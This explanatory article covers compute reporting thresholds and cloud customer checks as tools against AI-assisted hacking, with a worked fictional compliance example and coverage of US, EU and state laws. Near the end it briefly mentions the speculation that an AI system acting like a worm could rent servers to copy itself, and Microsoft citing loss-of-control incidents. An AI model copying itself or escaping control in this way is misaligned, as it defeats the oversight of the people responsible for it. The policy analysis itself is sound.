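# Reporting of computing clusters and cloud customers as a way to prevent AI-assisted hacking

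## How computing power, cloud rental and hacking are connected

Compute reporting is a form of AI regulation under which companies tell the government who owns large amounts of computing power ("compute"), who rents it, and whether anyone is using it to train a very large AI model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to require such reports from owners of very large computing clusters, developers of very large models, and cloud companies whose foreign customers train such models. The order was partly intended to keep AI that can break into computers away from people who would use it to do so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its reporting thresholds are still the usual starting point for debate.

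Whether reporting computing clusters and cloud customers could hinder a hacker depends on what the hacker uses the computers for.

### Training, inference and clusters

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or, when the model controls other software, an action. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, describes training as the stage of development that uses the most computing power, or compute. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a narrower task, typically take much less. One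 training run also takes far more compute than one answer, but most AI compute goes to inference because so many people are asking for answers.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took. The speed of a chip or a whole cluster is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A law can set a limit on either the total or the speed.

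Most AI chips are GPUs, processors originally designed for graphics that are also good at doing many calculations at once. A single GPU is much too slow to train a leading model, so developers use a computing cluster, which is many machines connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one task. During training, each chip processes its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next adjustment to the model, and this cycle repeats for weeks. If the network is slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting for those results. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, now treats the whole data center as the unit of compute when designing its products.

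This is why Biden's order defined a reportable cluster by its location and network as well as its speed. The machines had to sit in a single data center, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined speed above 10^20 operations per second. The network condition now excludes little. NVIDIA lists 0.45 terabytes (3.6 terabits) per second of network bandwidth for each of its newer Rubin chips, counting both directions. The single-site condition may also become outdated. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) stated that training a large system required chips in one place "with current technologies". Sastry and colleagues warned that large training efforts would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread them over many sites.

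### What the thresholds amount to in chips and days

A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty to report begins. For models, the order put it at 10^26 operations of training in total (a one with 26 zeros), with a lower figure for models that developers train mainly on biological data. For clusters it was the 10^20 operations per second just mentioned. Dividing one by the other gives the time that a cluster right at its threshold needs to train a model right at its own:

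10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes every chip runs at its theoretical maximum throughout, which never happens. If the cluster manages 40% of its maximum, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. So a cluster just big enough to require reporting could, in roughly a month, train a model that is also just big enough to require reporting.

Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes 100,000 chips at a round 10^15 FLOP/s each. That round number is close to the standard speed of the H100, NVIDIA's top AI chip when Biden signed the order. The H100's data sheet can mislead because it lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in training, with an asterisk. This figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. When it introduced the chip, NVIDIA (2022)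 explained that sparsity doubles the standard speed, and listed about 1,000 teraFLOPS without it. The exact figure without sparsity is 989 teraFLOPS, according to a guide to the chip by Spheron, a company that rents out H100s.

| Chip and number format | Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, with sparsity | 1.979 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| H100, 16-bit | 0.989 × 10^15 | about 101,000 |
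| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | about 5,700 |

The bottom row is included because the order counted operations without specifying a number format, and developers increasingly train with coarser, faster formats. The same legal threshold can therefore correspond to 100,000 chips or fewer than 6,000, depending on the chip's age and the number format used for the count. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips and reaches 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days. NVIDIA is also working on a national AI facility in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would exceed the cluster threshold by about 10%.

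A smaller cluster can train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold if it runs for longer. Ten thousand H100s would need around 290 days at 40% utilisation. A cluster far above its own threshold may never train a model, because its owner uses it to run a chatbot. A law meant to identify both large models and large clusters therefore needs a separate reporting requirement for each.

### Why regulators look at machines

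Sastry and colleagues give the standard explanation for regulating AI software by counting hardware, which is that compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI lack. It can be detected, withheld and measured, and it comes from very few suppliers. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can easily copy once they are published, and no inspector can tell from outside who has a copy or how they plan to use it.

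A large cluster is hard to hide by comparison. An eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 100,000 chips of the worked example would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed worldwide in 2023, though the number has surely grown since. Such buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and a power supply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold computing power equal to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a cluster of 100,000 would be about 0.5 percent of the total.

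Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government that wants to know about most of the world's large clusters could, in principle, start by contacting these five companies.

The compute used to train notable models grew about 350 million-fold in 13 years, according to a figure used by Sastry and colleagues. Developers paid for it because larger training runs kept producing more capable models. If more compute makes models more capable, and more capable models are more dangerous, then monitoring compute gives early warning of danger. Both links are approximate, and the same paper calls training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. It also points out that a regulator can't learn which models are in a data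 center just by locating it. The owner has to check and report that information.

### How cloud rental works

Few organisations that use large clusters own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider owns and maintains servers, storage and networks, and the customer uses them remotely. A service counts as IaaS if customers can run software of their own choosing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm's summary of a proposed US rule, describes this as software "that is not predefined". Chatbot users also rely on a distant data center, but the chatbot's operator has chosen the software, so this is not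 IaaS.

Leading developers sign contracts for whole data centers, while Spheron rents out H100s by the minute with no contract. In both cases the provider measures how much computing the customer uses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on this measurement. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows which chip was used can convert chip-hours into FLOP. An H100 running at full capacity performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations would appear on the bill as at least 28 million chip-hours, and nearer 70 million at realistic utilisation. The provider can work this out without opening the customer's files.

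A cloud provider may not know who is using its machines when it rents them to a reseller, which then rents them to others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security raised this problem in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on cloud customers. The bureau wrote that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not track who their customers are, which makes it hard for police to learn a hacker's identity even when they serve legal papers.

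### Three things a hacker can do with rented machines

Hackers rent for the same reasons as everyone else, and "a hacker using the cloud" can mean three quite different activities.

The oldest connection is the use of rented servers to launch ordinary attacks, with or without AI. Hackers use the servers to send malicious traffic, control machines they have already broken into, or store stolen data. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who have used American cloud services to steal trade secrets and sensitive data, spy, and target critical infrastructure, and who are hard to track because they move quickly to new servers. These attacks use too little compute to be detected with a FLOP threshold or a list of the country's largest clusters. Investigators want to know who rented the server, and they want the provider to tell them when an account starts behaving like an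 attacker's.

A hacker, or more plausibly a government that employs hackers, could also rent machines to train a model that can hack. The bureau's proposal warns that foreign actors might train large models on rented American clusters to assist or automate their attacks. Compute reporting suits this activity best if the model has to be very large, because the training run lasts weeks and is enormously expensive, so a report on the cluster or the run gives the state something definite to examine. If a small model is enough, no report is filed. Egan and Heim acknowledged this limit of their own scheme in 2023, writing that less advanced models that don't need massive compute can already enable more targeted cyberattacks, and that a threshold low enough to capture every model would overwhelm the government with information.

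The remaining possibility is to run a model that somebody else trained, which takes even less compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips" for inference. That is far below a cluster reporting threshold of tens of thousands of chips. Who could write a useful report, and what it would contain, depends on where the model runs. When the hacker uses a developer's own online service, the developer handles every request and can report suspicious ones. With an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, the hacker can run it on rented chips and the developer sees nothing. The cloud provider sees a small customer doing a modest amount of inference, like thousands of others.

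Training a model, running it and launching attacks overlap. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on hacking exercises is training, but it uses an amount of compute closer to what running the model takes. A hacker might also run the model and launch its attacks from the same rented account. Still, most of the disagreement over compute reporting is easier to understand if one asks which of the three activities a speaker has in mind. Supporters of cluster reports are usually thinking about training, whereas a police officer who complains about anonymous server rental is thinking about launching attacks.

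### Reports, customer checks and licences

The duties that governments might impose also differ more than the word "reporting" suggests.

Reporting, in the strict sense, means informing the government. Under the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024), owners would report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster every quarter, but would not need approval to keep operating. Banks also file suspicious activity reports, but they do so when a customer's conduct looks illicit, largely regardless of size.

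A customer check means finding out who is renting computing power. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. They verify a client's identity and find out who really controls a company before doing business with it. A check does not in itself send anything to the government, so Heim and colleagues distinguish checks from reporting. They think that in many cases a cloud provider should collect and keep information, and hand it over only when existing law compels it to, for instance under a warrant. For something like a very large training run, they accept that regulators may want to receive reports automatically. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers included separate duties to check the identity of foreign customers in general and to report those who train large models.

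Some researchers, and Microsoft's president Brad Smith, have suggested that developers should need a licence to use very large amounts of compute. Licensing goes much further than reporting because the state can refuse permission. Critics object that licences would keep small competitors out, concentrate power, and risk letting large companies capture the regulator. Sastry and colleagues describe these objections without resolving them.

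Heim and colleagues use airlines to show how one business can carry out several such duties. An airline keeps records on its passengers, verifies who they are, and turns some away at the gate. A cloud company could do the same with its customers, but the duties would affect hackers unevenly. Identity checks affect all three uses of rented machines, until the hacker finds a false name or a careless reseller. Reports that depend on size affect training and little else. A licence requirement would affect hackers only where a cloud company refused to rent to anyone without a licence, since a hacker who is already breaking the law has no other reason to apply for one.

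## The case for reporting large clusters and training runs to government

Supporters of cluster reports expect them to come from the few companies that can train the largest models, not from hackers. A model that is very good at breaking into computers will probably exist inside one of those companies for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, and supporters want the government to know about it during that time.

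### What a government could do with early notice

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them. While the model's weights are only on the developer's own machines, a government that knows about the model can patch its own systems, help banks and power companies do the same, and find out whether the developer's security would stop a foreign intelligence service. Once somebody steals the weights, the government can do much less. The thief can run the model on a few dozen chips, far too few to appear in any cluster report, and can pass on copies. So the most useful part of a report for preventing hacking is probably the description of how the developer guards its weights.

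The Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the reporting rule, argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the government must prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors who use powerful models in ways that threaten national defence, and so needed to see the results of developers' own safety tests. These include tests of whether a model can find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. The bureau said the results would let the government decide which dangers to counter and whether the safeguards against theft and misuse were good enough.

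Most of the bureau's reasoning, though, is about military suppliers rather than hacking. These suppliers will want to build AI into aircraft, missile launchers and security software, and they need models that are available, reliable and hard to sabotage. This emphasis fits the bureau's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry in support of national defence. Critics dispute whether the law covers this reporting requirement.

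Officials described the purpose of reporting in broader terms. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that reports would help officials understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, described a more ambitious aim, telling the press that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024).

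Sastry and colleagues make the general case for what they call "visibility". If a law requires safety measures for frontier training runs, the authorities can punish a violation only if they learn of it. Forecasting depends on the same information, and Sastry and colleagues compare it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which needs data on current conditions to project future warming. They also think openness could calm rivalry between states. They cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created dangerous political pressure to build up the American arsenal. Two countries that can only guess at each other's AI projects might make the same kind of mistake.

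Even very large clusters may be hard to identify without reports. Sastry and colleagues write that public information gives a rough idea of who has a lot of compute, and that satellite images can help. But most large data centers house general-purpose machines, and from above they may look much like the ones full of AI chips. Because developers mostly rent their compute, the government needs reports from them as well as from cluster owners, and it can then compare the two. If an owner reports a very large cluster but no developer reports a training run there, officials know to ask the owner about it.

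All of this relies on companies reporting honestly, and some supporters of the rule wanted a check on that. The Future of Life Institute's comment on the proposed rule, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, called for a confidential channel for workers to report dangers independently of their employers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also asked for a registry of every large collection of advanced chips in the country. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise recommended a voluntary reporting route for company staff and outsiders.

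### Who had to report, and at what size

President Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting requirements. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to tell the government about their training, security and test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it.

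A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One official example is a model that enables powerful hacking operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards that stop ordinary users from using the dangerous abilities.

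Nobody can confidently apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order used compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department chose better technical conditions. The bureau's September 2024 proposal kept the compute figures but simplified the trigger, so that any training run above 10^26 operations would require a notice, whatever the model was for.

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
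|---|---|---|
| Training run | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | a single data center | no condition |

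The bureau gave no reason for raising the minimum network speed. A cluster on a 200-gigabit network would have counted under the order but not under the proposal. Dropping the single-site condition probably made more difference. Both texts cover "transitively connected" machines, so two machines with no direct link belong to the same cluster if each connects to a third. A company could arguably have stayed below the order's threshold by splitting its chips between two data centers, but the proposal would have treated them as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough.

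The bureau also partly settled how to count operations from chip data sheets. Owners had to exclude the doubling that chipmakers advertise for sparsity and count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but the bureau still did not specify a number format.

The proposed duty fell on any "covered U.S. person", which included citizens, permanent residents, American organisations with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Very few of them own computers capable of 10^20 operations per second. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering its questions, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. A model that a foreign government trained at home on its own chips would not have appeared in the reports,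 however good it was at hacking.

### One company's filing

Larkfield is a fictional American developer that has never owned a large cluster. In June it will take delivery of 30,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips at a site in Ohio. At 4 × 10^15 operations per second each, in the 16-bit format, the cluster reaches 1.2 × 10^20, which is over the threshold. On August 1 Larkfield plans to start a training run of 40 days, during which it expects the chips to manage 40% of their maximum speed:

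1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 40 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The training run is also over its threshold. Larkfield settled on these plans in February. The proposed rule would have required notices by the 15th of January, April, July and October, each including plans for the next six months. If it had become law, Larkfield's first notice would have been due on April 15, before Larkfield had any chips. That notice would have covered plans up to October 15, so it would have had to include both the cluster and the training run. Larkfield would have sent it by email.

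The email only opens the exchange. The bureau replies with questions, say on May 1, and Larkfield has 30 calendar days to answer. If the answers are incomplete, it has 14 days to send better ones, and if the bureau wants something clarified, seven. The questions must cover four topics:

- the training Larkfield is doing or planning, including how it protects the process against sophisticated attackers, both physically and electronically;
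- who owns the model's weights, who holds them, and how they guard them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers behave like attackers and try to bring out harmful abilities, and what Larkfield has done about the results;
- anything else that bears on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

In May, Larkfield can describe its security plans in detail, but it has no test results because the model does not exist yet. Officials who worry about theft have two months to study the plans before training begins, although the proposal would not let them forbid the run or require better security.

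Larkfield reports the cluster's arrival in its July notice and finishes training around September 10. It reports the finished run in its October notice, due on the 15th. If the bureau sends its next questions on November 1, Larkfield's answers, now with red-team results, are due on December 1. If the company releases the model to the public on October 1, the government learns how well the model hacks two months after the public gets access. The bureau might have worded its earlier questions to close this gap, but the timetable alone doesn't give Buchanan what he wanted, and the proposal contains no waiting period before release.

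From then on Larkfield uses the cluster to run the model for paying customers. It has nothing further to report, because the proposal covers only very large training runs and the building or acquisition of clusters. It just has to confirm every quarter, for seven quarters, that it has nothing new to declare. The last confirmation is due in July, 21 months after the October notice.

If Larkfield had ignored the rule, it would have faced the penalties in the bureau's existing regulation on industry surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 702*, to which the rule would have been added. Under that regulation, when a company doesn't answer a survey, the bureau can issue a subpoena, and if the company defies that, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance. A person who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.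 The fine is trivial for a firm that has just bought 30,000 AI chips, though the threat of prison might matter more to its executives. Mondaq's legal analysis *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* called it "unclear" whether the rule would have much force. The penalties also apply to people who have received a survey or other request, which describes the bureau's follow-up questions better than the first email that Larkfield has to send unprompted.

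The same regulation requires the bureau to keep Larkfield's survey answers confidential, and an official who wilfully discloses them faces the same fine and prison term. These penalties deter leaks by officials but do little to stop spies. A government office that collects training plans and security measures from every leading developer holds what a foreign hacker would want before attempting a theft. Sastry and colleagues, who favour visibility, warn that such a collection would be "a uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state espionage. They add that even one employee moving from the regulator to a competitor or another country could have serious consequences, and that reporting could in this way defeat its own purpose. The bureau evidently saw the problem, since it called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

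It would be easy to overrate this objection, though, because the weights themselves need never leave the developer.

### What became of the reports

Some companies reported before the proposed rule existed. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, said it required companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model". The requirement she described was broader than the one in the order. That September, the bureau assessed that all or virtually all models in use were below the 10^26 threshold, so the early reports on models may have been largely about plans.

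The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024) announced that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they owned. The department named no companies and gave no numbers, but the announcement is still good evidence that the reporting mechanism worked at least once, and that developers handed over safety results when the government told them to.

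The quarterly reporting system never started. Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The bureau had planned to add the reporting duty to the federal code as section 702.7, but the relevant part still ended at section 702.6 on July 20, 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15* (2026), the government's online version of the code.

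Those remaining sections include the general power to survey industry, which the bureau used for the 2024 survey without needing a new rule. A later administration could try this again, though how far the Defense Production Act reaches is disputed.

Trump has since returned to part of the problem with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed in June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary scheme for developers whose models score above a certain level. These developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no compute threshold, does not require anyone to report clusters, and expressly rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences.

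An administration that rejected compulsory reports has thus accepted much of the argument for visibility, since it still wants to examine a model's hacking ability before most other people can use it. It would learn more from access to the model than from Larkfield's answers. But the scheme depends on developers taking part. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The briefing also repeats the worry about espionage, because federal systems would again hold sensitive details of models and cyber threats.

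### Duties that count training compute today

Laws that apply to models and their developers still use compute thresholds. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European threshold is the lowest. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. A cluster at the old American threshold, running at 40% of its maximum, would reach 10^25 operations in about three days. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can learn this before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may accept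 or reject the argument.

Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among these risks. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

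California passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen, the same threshold as in Biden's order. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, while the federal proposal had left unclear whether to combine them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives reports of critical safety incidents.

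Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the California legislature's concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", but the law's operative text treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This excludes an ordinary break-in in which a criminal directs the model. The law also requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they protect unreleased weights from theft, which is closer to the case for reporting. Developers may redact details that would weaken their security, so a state official could learn less from the framework than the Commerce Department would have learned from its confidential questions.

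Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The earlier version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. The final version drops the cost test and follows California in placing basic duties on every developer of a model above 10^26 operations and heavier ones on large developers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the threshold for large developers is $500 million in revenue, and cyberattacks are among the harms the law targets. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating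 Development Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^25 | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
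| Start date | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| What developers report | the model itself, serious incidents | catastrophic risk assessments, critical safety incidents | disclosures, safety incidents |
| Duty to report clusters | none | none | none |

The two state laws may be vulnerable. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

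Larkfield's model, at 1.7 × 10^26 operations, is above all three thresholds. The company must notify the European Commission if it offers the model in Europe. If its revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish a framework under California's law and, from January, file disclosures in New York. None of these laws requires Larkfield to tell a government that it has 30,000 chips in Ohio. If it had bought the chips only to rent them out, it would not have to report anything under these laws.

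## The case for making cloud providers identify and report customers

Supporters of customer checks point out that if Larkfield had bought its 30,000 chips to rent out, only Larkfield would know who was using them. Anyone who can't afford a cluster of that size has to rent one, which means opening an account, agreeing to terms and paying. During those steps, the provider can still ask who the customer is and refuse the business. Once the training run ends, the customer has a model file that it can copy anywhere, so it is too late to check.

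### The provider as a checkpoint

Egan and Heim argue that governments can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. A cloud customer has only the computing power it is using at that moment, and the provider can see how much that is and switch it off. A government that works through cloud companies can therefore concentrate on the heaviest users and adjust the rules as it learns more. Export controls have to be blunt because an exporter can't recall a chip or control what the buyer does with it. A buyer can also collect many small shipments and assemble them into a large cluster.

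Providers also already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Egan and Heim conclude that the scheme can work without compromising privacy, which its critics dispute. In 2023, when they wrote, no American cloud company had to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese firm that could not legally buy those chips could use them over the internet, and there was no official mechanism for detecting this.

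In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Security is the role most directly connected to hacking. A developer that rents its cluster keeps the weights of its unreleased model on the provider's machines, so a thief can steal them by breaking into either company. Egan and Heim similarly argue that the voluntary cybersecurity promises seven leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 would be effective only if compute providers carried them out too.

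The government could also use the provider's bills to check developers' own reports. Egan and Heim point out that if a future law applies above a certain amount of compute, the provider is best placed to notice when a customer has reached that amount.

### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim's proposal borrows from banking. The government would set a threshold in total computing operations, high enough to exempt most customers, and review it periodically because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Providers would gather information on customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records, and report any who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Officials would write the profiles, so providers would not have to decide what makes a customer dangerous. A unit in the Commerce Department would design and enforce the scheme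 with industry. American diplomats would try to persuade other countries to adopt the same standards, since customers could otherwise avoid the rules by renting abroad.

A customer could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work between providers. Someone planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could do half of it with one provider, save the half-trained model, and finish training it with another. Each provider would count 0.6 × 10^26 operations, well below a threshold of 10^26. The providers could discover this only by sharing information about their customers, which may violate antitrust law because they are competitors. Egan and Heim therefore ask the government to publish guidance on what cloud companies may tell one another.

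The scheme doesn't cover inference, so it would do nothing about a criminal who rents a few dozen chips to run somebody else's model. It is meant for customers such as a foreign military that wants to build its own model on American machines. It looks quite strong against them, because a customer that large can't easily pass for an ordinary one.

### Microsoft's proposal and the open-weight problem

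Microsoft, which owns one of the largest clouds, has supported customer checks for years. In July 2023 it promised to support an expanded know-your-customer scheme and licences for highly capable models (Microsoft, 2023). That September, Smith (2023) asked senators to require AI developers to "know their customer, their cloud, and their content". His latest version of the proposal is in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a Microsoft white paper he presented in Washington on December 8.

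The white paper calls on governments to expand customer checks at several points between the chip and the final user. Providers would identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities" and who ultimately controls that access. They would then monitor for signs of account hijacking, evasion of the rules, and serious misuse. Smith wants the law to also require providers to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

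The plan follows the model of rules against money laundering, and its checks would extend to intermediaries, according to the account of Smith's blog post in KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*. Large providers would share their checking tools with small ones. This matters because a hacker who fails Microsoft's check will look for a company that doesn't run one. The white paper also proposes that countries agree on a common minimum for verifying customers and owners, so that criminals can't choose countries with weaker checks.

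The argument for checking customers at the cloud provider is strongest for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can fully withdraw the model, and the developer can no longer refuse a hacker's request or close the hacker's account. NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, reports that Smith offers customer checks as an answer to this problem. Protection would then come from the provider and would not depend only on restrictions in the model. The hacker still needs chips to run the model, and if the hacker rents them, the cloud company may be the only business left that could refuse service.

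How urgent this is depends on how well open-weight models can hack. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. If that gap holds, by next summer anyone will be able to download a model that hacks roughly as well as the closed models that developers keep behind access controls this winter.

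Microsoft does not want to stop developers from publishing open-weight models. It has argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix flaws, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. It would also exempt open-weight models from the government testing it proposes for the most advanced systems. The company wants to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. If developers may publish these models without government testing, preventing their use in hacking depends heavily on cloud companies.

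The white paper's summary does not quite fit this argument. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it on a few dozen rented chips is not obtaining frontier-scale compute, and nobody has given them elevated access. Read literally, the summary gives the provider no reason to check such a customer at the start, so the provider would have to notice the misuse later. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, describes the proposal more broadly, as a requirement to know the customers "who are accessing AI models". A law worded that way could cover the small customer, but it would also cover millions of harmless ones. The case for checks on open-weight models therefore requires a much lower trigger than the case for checks on training.

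A hacker can also avoid the cloud by buying chips. Zorz describes the four to seven months as the time before attackers run something comparable "on their own hardware", and a few dozen chips fit in a small room. A supporter of checks could answer that buying chips costs far more than renting them for a week, takes longer, and leaves physical evidence. Many criminals would presumably rather rent, but the attackers most worth stopping, such as well-funded state-backed groups, can buy chips most easily.

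Egan and Heim suggest in a footnote that an AI system behaving like a computer worm might try to rent machines to copy itself onto. A provider that dealt only with verified people and companies would make this harder. This was speculation in 2023. Microsoft now cites "loss-of-control incidents" from the second half of 2026 as a reason to legislate, although it does not claim that an AI system rented its own servers in any of them.

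Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies, relying on press reports, writes that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill. Some observers also suspect that the plan would benefit Microsoft's business.

### An order about ordinary servers

The American government sought identity checks on cloud customers before anyone proposed them as an AI policy. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to write rules requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

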